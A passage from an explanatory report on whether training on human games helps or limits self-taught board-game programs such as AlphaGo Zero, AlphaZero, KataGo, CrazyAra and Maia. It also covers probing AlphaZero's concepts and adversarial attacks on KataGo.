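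The two networks also learned from very different amounts of data. The KGS collection that DeepMind described in 2016 held 160,000 games by strong amateurs, while the self-taught network had 4.9 million games, by players that kept improving. This probably helps explain an odd result. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it was better at predicting who would win their games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's main text credits the imitation network with the better predictions of the winner, which conflicts with the authors' own table of final errors.)

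Silver said that the supervised approach had achieved "a surprisingly high performance" but that RL was essential for going far beyond human level. The experiment supports both claims, but it is not evidence that a network that starts with imitation and continues with RL would end up weaker than one trained by RL alone.

### AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win is the best-known comparison but the least useful for isolating the effect of human data, because DeepMind had also changed the inputs, the network, the search and the training algorithm. AlphaGo Zero also ran on a twelfth as many TPUs, which makes its win more impressive but doesn't explain it.

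DeepMind measured the effect of the network design separately. It trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual one raised the rating by more than 600 Elo, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. None of the four networks learned from human games, so none of this gain of roughly 1,200 points came from removing human games.

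A player rated 1,200 Elo points higher is expected to win 99.9% of games, and would win 100 in a row about 90% of the time. If the gain carried over to the match, the new network design alone could have produced the 100–0 score.

It is tempting to take this further. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so subtracting 1,200 for the network seems to leave about 250 for everything else, including the human games. The subtraction isn't valid, because the value of one improvement depends on which others are already in place. The first AlphaGo provides a good example. Silver and colleagues tested versions with and without each component, using a simple pattern-based policy when they left out the policy network:

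| How the program judged positions | Simple policy | Policy network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network only | 1,655 | 2,177 | 522 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 | 2,416 | 959 |
| Both | 2,077 | 2,890 | 813 |

Adding the policy network raised AlphaGo's rating by 522 to 959 points, depending on which other components the program already had. When added separately to the version with only a value network, the policy network gained 522 points and rollouts gained 422. The sum of those gains predicts a rating of 2,599 for the complete program, which actually reached 2,890. The same method predicts 3,036 when starting from the version with only rollouts, which is too high.

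Those figures at least come from a single tournament, whereas separate experiments may also differ in opponents, thinking times and hardware. In another test of the first AlphaGo, using eight GPUs instead of one raised its rating from 2,181 to 2,890 with no change in what it had learned.

The architecture experiment also held the training games fixed. In a full self-play run, a better network produces better training games, so its advantage could grow over time. Elo gaps between related programs can be misleading too, because, as Silver noted, a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the ratings to keep this bias from inflating them.

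### AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master

The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is the closest to a controlled test of training without human games. Both programs used the same network architecture, RL algorithm, tree search and hardware. But Master's training started from human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points higher, which implies that it should win about 87% of games against Master. This is close to the result of their match, in which AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games.

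Master's rating in the tournament was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, which is 77% of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. A program that still used human games therefore achieved most of the improvement. Schrittwieser attributed Master's much lower need for computation mainly to the combined network, which had better training and a better architecture.

The remaining 327 points reflect at least three differences: Master started from human games, used handcrafted features and used rollouts. These may not all have favored AlphaGo Zero. Rollouts greatly improved the first AlphaGo, but Master's value network was much better, and averaging its estimates with the results of crude, fast games may have made them worse. In that case, some or all of AlphaGo Zero's lead came from dropping rollouts. If the handcrafted features or the rollouts still helped Master, starting from human games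 may have lowered its rating by more than 327 points.

Training time also affects the comparison. The paper does not report how many games or days Master trained for. AlphaGo Zero passed Master only well into its 40-day run, at about day 23 according to one participant in the question session. If DeepMind had stopped after two weeks, Master, which used human data, would have looked better.

It is unclear how directly Master learned from people. Okun reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 that Silver had described Master as trained entirely on the self-play games of earlier AlphaGo versions. But according to the paper published that October, Master's training began with supervised learning from human data. Both accounts could be loosely true, since the earlier versions had learned from human games. If the Wuzhen account is accurate, though, Master learned from human games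 only indirectly, and the match compared two programs that had both learned mainly from machine play.

The match also had less variety than one would expect from 100 games. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, pointed out in the AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) that the 20 published games used essentially two openings, with about the first 20 moves identical. Master had varied its openings more against human professionals, and Redmond wondered whether this was really the same version. He still expected the choice of opening to have little or no effect on the overall score.

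The published results don't show how much AlphaGo Zero gained by dropping human games. All its differences from Master together were worth 327 Elo points, and dropping human games could account for all of that, none of it, or more than all of it. Its larger gain over AlphaGo Lee came much more from the new network and from training on the results of search than from dropping human games. Silver and Hassabis credited the change of algorithm with making the system much more powerful and efficient.

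Silver's explanation of how the team fixed AlphaGo's delusions also gives reason to doubt that human data imposes a permanent ceiling. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the errors came partly from the human data and partly from the search and the learning algorithm, and that more RL should correct them "no matter where you start". If he is right, a program that starts with human games should eventually unlearn their mistakes, as the head-start view predicts.

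DeepMind's imitation network had the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind could have tested this by training the imitation network further through self-play and comparing the two learning curves, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

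## Chess, shogi and open Go engines, 2017 to 2026: did human games limit or speed learning?

In December 2017, AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, showed that the same method works in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It always started from random parameters, so it couldn't show whether an early advantage from training on human games would last. Most of the evidence about human games came later, from programmers outside DeepMind who rebuilt the method on much smaller budgets.

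### What AlphaZero changed

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) describes AlphaZero as a more generic version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, because chess games often end in draws. It also does not use AlphaGo Zero's rotated and reflected copies of positions, which make no sense in chess because pawns only move forward. DeepMind dropped the copies for Go as well, which removed one of the built-in aids that Marcus had pointed out. The newest network played all the training games without first having to beat the previous best. Apart from the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule, the settings were the same for all three games.

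People still supplied the exact rules and a network designed for grids. That design suits chess less well than Go because a queen can cross the whole board in one move. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network.

| Game | Training time | Overtook | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
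| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run at about 44 million games. Tesauro had doubted that self-play would suit chess, which has no dice to force variety. AlphaZero got its variety from random noise and from sampling its moves. Unlike TD-Gammon, it also learned from a deep search.

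### The matches with Stockfish

Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition between chess programs. It searched about 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 60,000. At the time, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that strong players and programmers had written and tuned, and it did not imitate human games. Its match against AlphaZero therefore compared self-play with human design and has little bearing on whether human examples help or hurt.

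*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first match between DeepMind's AlphaZero and Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. Critics complained that the conditions handicapped Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for the hard ones. It also had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions while running 64 threads, and it played without an opening book, a file of prepared first moves.

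The *Science* paper answered most of these criticisms. In the 1,000-game match, Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. DeepMind also played matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and others from the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC. AlphaZero won them all clearly. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *AlphaZero*, described the paper as answering the critics with fairer comparisons and "no important differences".

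AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish did shrink, however. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 64% in 2017 and 57.5% in 2018. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 52 points, although both programs' settings changed between the matches. The complaint that the hardware was unequal can't be fully resolved, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use.

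DeepMind's next program, MuZero, also dropped the rules from its search and learned a substitute. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move changes those numbers, and a third computes a policy and a value from them. The search runs entirely on these predictions. Training only requires them to give the right policy, value and reward, so the numbers need not describe a recognizable board. People still had to supply the real game, which determined the legal moves and the winner. Zhang and colleagues report that MuZero excelled at board games and also set the best results on Atari video games, where no simple list of rules is available for the search.

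### What starting from nothing costs

DeepMind did not release its trained networks, so anyone who wanted a similar program had to train one themselves. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), attempts to copy the first AlphaGo made little progress because outsiders couldn't easily get enough master games, and copying spread quickly after AlphaGo Zero, which needed none. That is probably only part of the reason, since Facebook had already trained a Go program called Darkforest to predict human moves. Still, it suggests that self-play has a practical advantage, because nobody controls access to the data.

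Learning without human games took a lot of computation. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs and then beat top human players 20–0. Leela Zero, started by the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, trained for years on volunteers' GPUs. Leela Chess Zero used the same approach for chess. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) counts both volunteer efforts as successes.

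David Wu then greatly reduced the computation needed with KataGo, an open Go program that also started from random play and used no human games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, using 1.4 GPU-years compared with ELF's 74. He puts AlphaZero's Go run at 41 TPU-years, though 5,000 TPUs running for the full 13 days would come to about 178 TPU-years.

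KataGo played 4.2 million games, close to the 4.9 million of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but its games took far less computation. At first it searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, while AlphaGo Zero and ELF used 1,600. Only the turns with longer searches became training examples, while the quick turns let it finish more games and so collect more results. It also began with a small network, which by Wu's formula took about 1/24 as much computation to run as the final one, and enlarged it as it improved.

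Wu measured each technique's effect by repeating the first two days of training with only that technique removed. The last column shows how much longer the full program would have needed to train without it.

| Technique | What it does | Specific to Go? | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Searches most turns only briefly | No | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration, then pruning | Tries unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training target | No | 1.25 times |
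| Global pooling | Lets each part of the network use information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to guess the opponent's next move | No | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score targets | Trains the network to predict who ends up with each point, and the final margin | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Game features | Gives the network liberties, ladders and safe areas, plus two minor endgame rules | Yes | 1.55 times |

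The two Go-specific techniques save a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones about 3.6, which multiply to a total saving of 9.1 before rounding. Wu thought 9.1 was an underestimate, because the benefit of several techniques was still growing when the two-day runs stopped. He attributed some of the remaining gap with ELF to differences in engineering.

KataGo learns to predict the final owner of each of the board's 361 points as well as the winner. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the large ownership errors are all in that corner. A program that learns only from the result has to work out over many games which part of the board it misjudged. The ownership labels come from applying the scoring rules to the finished game, so no expert has to provide them, but Wu had to know that ownership was worth predicting. In KataGo, as in TD-Gammon, human knowledge of the game made learning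 faster without any human examples.

These efficiency gains don't automatically carry over to chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) calls KataGo the closest practical precedent for training a chess engine with little computation, but warns that chess may need its computation allocated differently. Reaching top strength also still took a lot of computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found serious weaknesses in KataGo but calls it the strongest publicly available Go program of its time. It puts the training of KataGo's latest networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run.

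### Imitators that outplay the people they copied

A program that only copies people can become better than they are, contrary to the simplest form of the ceiling hypothesis. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next character in written records of chess games from Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. The networks never received the rules, a view of the board or a reward for winning, and they played without search. The first two reached ratings of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data.

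They did so only when the researchers lowered the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable moves. At temperature τ, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a position has one good move and three blunders, and each player in the data finds the good move 40% of the time and plays each blunder 20% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly has the same probabilities at temperature 1 and plays no better than they do. At temperature 0.5, the good move's share rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. At 0.1, it is 99.7%. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among the players, which the good move wins because their mistakes are split among three blunders.

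If 50% of players choose a tempting blunder and 40% find the good move, a model trained on their games will almost always blunder at a temperature near zero, because it picks the most common move. Sampling this way works like a vote among the players, so it removes mistakes they make independently but repeats the ones many of them share even more often than they do.

The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three networks, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred often. They also write that when a network does surpass the players it was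 trained on, this is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A network that imitates weak players can play as they would without blunders, but it remains far weaker than AlphaZero.

A program that learns only from human games can play better if it also searches. In *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level*, Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019) built CrazyAra, a program for crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. They trained its network only on 569,537 human games, then added a tree search like AlphaZero's. A version of CrazyAra beat Justin Tan, the 2017 world champion, 4–1. Tan's rating was more than 400 points above the average in the training data. Five games is a small sample, and some players in the data were much better than the average, but the result makes sense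 because the network suggests moves that people tend to play, and the search uses the rules to look several moves ahead for the mistakes among them.

Learning only by imitating human games seems to level off. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports, based on DeepMind's training curves, that the imitation network in the AlphaGo Zero experiment plateaued near 3,500 Elo, while the self-taught network passed 4,000.

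### Does the head start last?

CrazyAra was trained first on human games and then by self-play, a combination that DeepMind did not report. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) had the human-trained network play a million games against itself on three GPUs over 18 days. Its rating rose by about 370 points, and it then beat a crazyhouse version of Stockfish by 61 wins to 36, with 3 draws.

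Czech thought the network had not reached its final strength. His figures don't settle this, because the network had gained 228 of the 370 points by the tenth of 50 updates, and the last three networks he rated were too close together to rank. Learning from human games had clearly not held the program at the human level. Self-play can unlearn a human habit, as it did early on when the program quickly dropped the two openings most popular with human players, mainly because White won so many of those games.

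Other habits may have survived. A player who had hosted one of the CrazyAra programs wrote in Lichess' *Release of MultiAra and Working With CrazyAra Engines* that its start from human games still gave it a distinctive style, like that of a superhuman person. This is one admirer's impression, and a style can last without making the program weaker.

Human games could also do lasting harm. If people almost never play a certain strong move, a network trained on their games will give it a tiny probability, the search will rarely examine it, and the network may never learn its value. The search includes random noise to prevent this, but the noise doesn't guarantee that the program follows up the move correctly. Czech found that getting the amount of exploration right was the most critical part of stable training. A program that starts from random parameters can have the same problem, since it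 may drop a good move early, before it has learned how to follow it up.

Czech's results come from a single run, with no matching run that started from random parameters, so they cannot show whether such a run would eventually have caught up with CrazyAra or overtaken it. AlphaGo Master, which also began with human games, ended up weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but the two differed in other ways too.

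On this evidence, human games speed up learning in board games, and nobody has shown that they limit a program that goes on to train by self-play. The benefit depends on the available hardware. Skipping the stage of random play saves hours with 5,000 TPUs, but a project with three GPUs may be impossible without human games, which is why Czech started with them. KataGo reduced this advantage in Go by cutting the compute needed for the early stages of training.

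### Stockfish's neural evaluation

Stockfish took a different route to learning from machine play. Leela Chess Zero beat it in one TCEC final in 2019 and another in early 2020. Stockfish won the title back that July, still using its handwritten formula to evaluate positions. In August 2020 its developers adopted a neural evaluation called NNUE, which Yu Nasu had designed for shogi programs in 2018. NNUE's input is a list of which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few entries in that list, so the program updates the first and largest layer of the network with a few additions instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor and for Stockfish's traditional search, which still examines millions of positions a second.

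Stockfish's developers did not train its neural networks on human games. The first networks learned to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to positions after a short search. Those scores came from a handwritten formula for evaluating positions, so the networks inherited human chess knowledge indirectly. From 2021 the developers also trained networks on billions of positions from the self-play of Leela Chess Zero, which had started from random parameters. In 2024 they removed the handwritten formula from Stockfish altogether.

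Stockfish had already regained the lead before it adopted its new evaluation, and it kept that lead afterwards, winning every TCEC season from late 2020 through 2024, usually with Leela Chess Zero second. The stronger engine is therefore the one with more human design. Stockfish's search still uses rules hand-tuned over decades to decide which moves to skip, while Leela learned its move choices from scratch.

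## How far people could understand the self-taught Go and chess players

DeepMind's Go program became only slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves when DeepMind stopped training it on human games. Silver and colleagues report that the imitation network, which had learned from amateur games, predicted 54.3% of the moves, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run.

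Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The figures support this only weakly, because a network that had never seen a human game agreed with professionals about half the time, with about 250 legal moves to choose from. But some of that agreement must come from positions with only one sensible move, and a network trained on professional games would probably have agreed with professionals more than 54.3% of the time, which would widen the gap between it and the self-taught network.

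### Familiar moves, strange moves

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people already knew. Five common joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have worked out, appeared in its games during the three-day run. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner sequence. By 47 hours it favoured one that professionals also play often, and it later switched to a variation that had been unknown.

But AlphaGo Zero did not learn in the order people do. After three hours it played like a human beginner, capturing as many stones as it could, but it learned ladders only much later. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board in a zigzag, threatening capture at every step. Human beginners learn this early, probably because each step repeats the last, so they can picture the moves ahead. AlphaGo Zero's delay may have little to do with the lack of human games, because DeepMind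 dropped the first AlphaGo's ladder feature at the same time.

Professionals disagreed about how strange AlphaGo Zero's play was. Mok Jin-seok, who ran South Korea's national Go team, said in October 2017 that it seemed to play more like a human than its predecessors, though he had seen only a few games. The best-known remarks about inhuman Go concern those predecessors. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, as saying that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". He had lost to AlphaGo Master, whose training began with human games.

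Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* attributes such moves to learning with "little or no reliance on human historic gameplay", but that version of AlphaGo had learned from human games too. Reinforcement learning and search were enough to lead it to an unfamiliar move despite that training. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated that a human would play the move one time in 10,000. AlphaGo Zero can't make such an estimate because it has no model of human play.

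### Maia, a chess program that predicts people

In chess, the gap between self-taught programs and programs that imitate people is larger, at least for ordinary players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which has a network based on AlphaZero's but learns to predict human moves. Its developers trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one version for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. They compared Maia with Stockfish and the self-taught Leela Chess Zero.

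Maia did worst when its version for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. It was right 46% of the time, which equals the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version on players of any level. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, Maia's lead over the two engines falls to about 5 percentage points at higher ratings.

| Moves to predict | Imitator | Self-taught program | Stockfish |
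|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals at Go | 54.3% | 49.0% (3 days), 51.3% (40 days) | Not applicable |
| Chess players rated 1100 | Over 50% (Maia) | At most 46% (Leela) | About 35% |

Part of Maia's lead comes from predicting mistakes, which strong programs rarely choose. Stockfish predicted human moves poorly even though it still used its handwritten formula at the time. Training a program to predict people's moves makes it play like a person in a way that giving it human knowledge does not.

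Even Maia doesn't play exactly like the people it copies. The version for 1100-rated players earned a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess, perhaps because it picks the most common move and so avoids many of the blunders that individual players make. Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), replaced the nine networks with a single one trained on 169 million games, partly so that its predictions would change more consistently from one skill level to the next.

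### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program can choose moves that look strange to people and still represent the board using concepts people know. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in the program's network.

They ran positions from human games through the network and recorded its activations, the 16,384 numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each concept, they then fitted a probe to one layer's activations:

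estimate = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on w pushes most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe too simple to work out a difficult concept on its own, so a good estimate suggests that the network has already done most of the work. The score for a concept with a range of values is:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the concept's average)

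A probe that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The concepts included the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and mobility. There were also 116 others, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin.

The probes found many of the concepts in the network. By the tenth layer, they could predict Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was looking ahead to some extent even without its search. For many concepts, the probes did better on the activations than on the raw board, which means the network had computed something useful from its input.

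Most of this knowledge appeared quickly and early in the million steps of training. The probe for Stockfish's score detected very little in the first 16,000 steps, and its accuracy levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing fast. At first, the network's evaluations depended mainly on material (the value of the pieces each side has left). King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run produced much the same sequence.

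The probe could barely detect some concepts, especially ones about pawns. Its errors could also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish's formula. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. The formula ignores this because Stockfish's search will find the capture anyway.

Even a successful probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept. The study also did not include a matching network trained on human games, so it shows that many human concepts were recognisable after self-play, but not whether more would have been recognisable after training on human games.

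### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Probing can only find concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero's search supplied the raw material. For a given position, it contains the line of play the program prefers and others it rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them:

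make the sum of |v(i)| as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a rejected line. If the condition holds, the preferred line has at least as much of v at every step, and v may represent the reason for preferring it. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping v small limits it to a few activations.

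This produces many directions, each a candidate concept, but most are useless. To filter them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept if this training improved its agreement with the final version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The next stage eliminated 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games accounted for them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

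Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

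Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, so White stands better after a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the analysis.

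The gains are encouraging, but the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The test on the early network did have that kind of control. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They reasonably doubt that such experienced players would be easy to prime, but without a control group the study can't rule it out.

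It is also unclear how well anyone understood the concepts, which have no names. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose a different move. One player found the right move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

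### What human Go players picked up

Go players learned from the programs without anyone extracting concepts for them, much as backgammon players had adopted TD-Gammon's openings. A study by Choi and colleagues, described in *Computers and chess masters*, found that the quality of moves in human games was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free Go engine based on deep learning came out. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points before levelling off. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

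Other things changed in those years, but Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment that helps isolate the cause. Go players in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that, in another study, Shin and colleagues found more new opening ideas and better moves in human games from 2018 to 2021, with novelty and quality tending to rise together.

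These studies use Go programs to judge the moves, so a player who memorises openings that a program rates highly will score better without necessarily understanding them. Human play has certainly become more like the programs' play. When researchers replayed 300 years of games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, its choices matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep rise after 2017. A program's play can therefore become more human-like without any change to the program.

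The improvement also did not come specifically from training engines without human games. The free engine came out months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so copies of that program cannot have caused the first gains.

### The plan that beats KataGo

KataGo had a weakness that no one had noticed in years of heavy use by professionals and amateurs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program only to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones with more search. During its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

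When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules still favoured the adversary. A simple restriction on passing stopped this, so the team trained another adversary against the restricted program.

The new adversary won on the board by luring KataGo into building a chain of stones that loops around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounding the loop from outside and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

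Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the adversary is not a good Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, a cycle that Elo ratings can't represent.

People can also carry out the plan themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, with no help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Others used the plan to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt. So people can understand the flaw quite easily now, though they needed a machine to find it.

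### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from handwritten positions containing such loops. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different version of the same plan to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas a convolutional network builds up its picture from small neighbourhoods. New attackers using loops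 beat all the defended programs in a large share of games.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on handwritten loop positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

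The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a 27% win rate against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each defence worked best against the attacks KataGo had already faced. The new loops differed in size and in what they enclosed, which hardly matters to a human defender.

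### Would human games have prevented it?

The argument that self-play causes the weakness rests mostly on ruling out other causes. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional network is not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining one. A program that plays only itself may never have a reason to build or attack these loops, so it may learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that fails on loops. But the researchers also say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

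Even if self-play causes this weakness, training on human games may not fix it. Strong players probably leave few large loops of this kind in their game records, because an opponent who sees the danger will stop the plan. People avoid the trap because they understand a general rule about when a group can be captured, and game records don't include that rule explicitly. People chose the handwritten positions to teach this lesson, so those positions were a more direct form of human help than ordinary games would be, but KataGo still failed to generalise from them.

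A little evidence comes from programs that did learn from people. AlphaGo had delusions even though it started from human games. Tseng and colleagues also discuss transformer-based Go networks that other researchers trained by supervised learning on a mixture of games by programs and people. One of these, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, handled loops better than a purely convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Because of the mixture, this is only weak evidence about the effect of learning from human games.

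A direct test would be to train a new attacker against each of two programs that differed only in whether they had started from human games. Neither group of researchers ran this test. They proposed instead to vary the opponents, for example by training against a population of different players, as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar.

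## StarCraft and Dota, 2018 and 2019: why AlphaStar kept human replays and OpenAI Five did not

Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind went back to training on human games. AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, began by imitating human players, and DeepMind kept steering it toward their play during the reinforcement learning that followed. Over the same period, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 with almost no data from human games, and in April 2019 the program beat the world champions. A complicated game therefore doesn't always require human examples, but OpenAI's team put a lot of its own knowledge of Dota into the training.

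### Why StarCraft is hard to learn from nothing

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and AlphaStar takes thousands of actions before it receives the result. Players can see enemy units only when their own units are nearby. Vinyals and colleagues chose not to use search, which needs an accurate model of the game. AlphaStar therefore lacked the procedure AlphaGo Zero had used to find better moves to learn from in every position.

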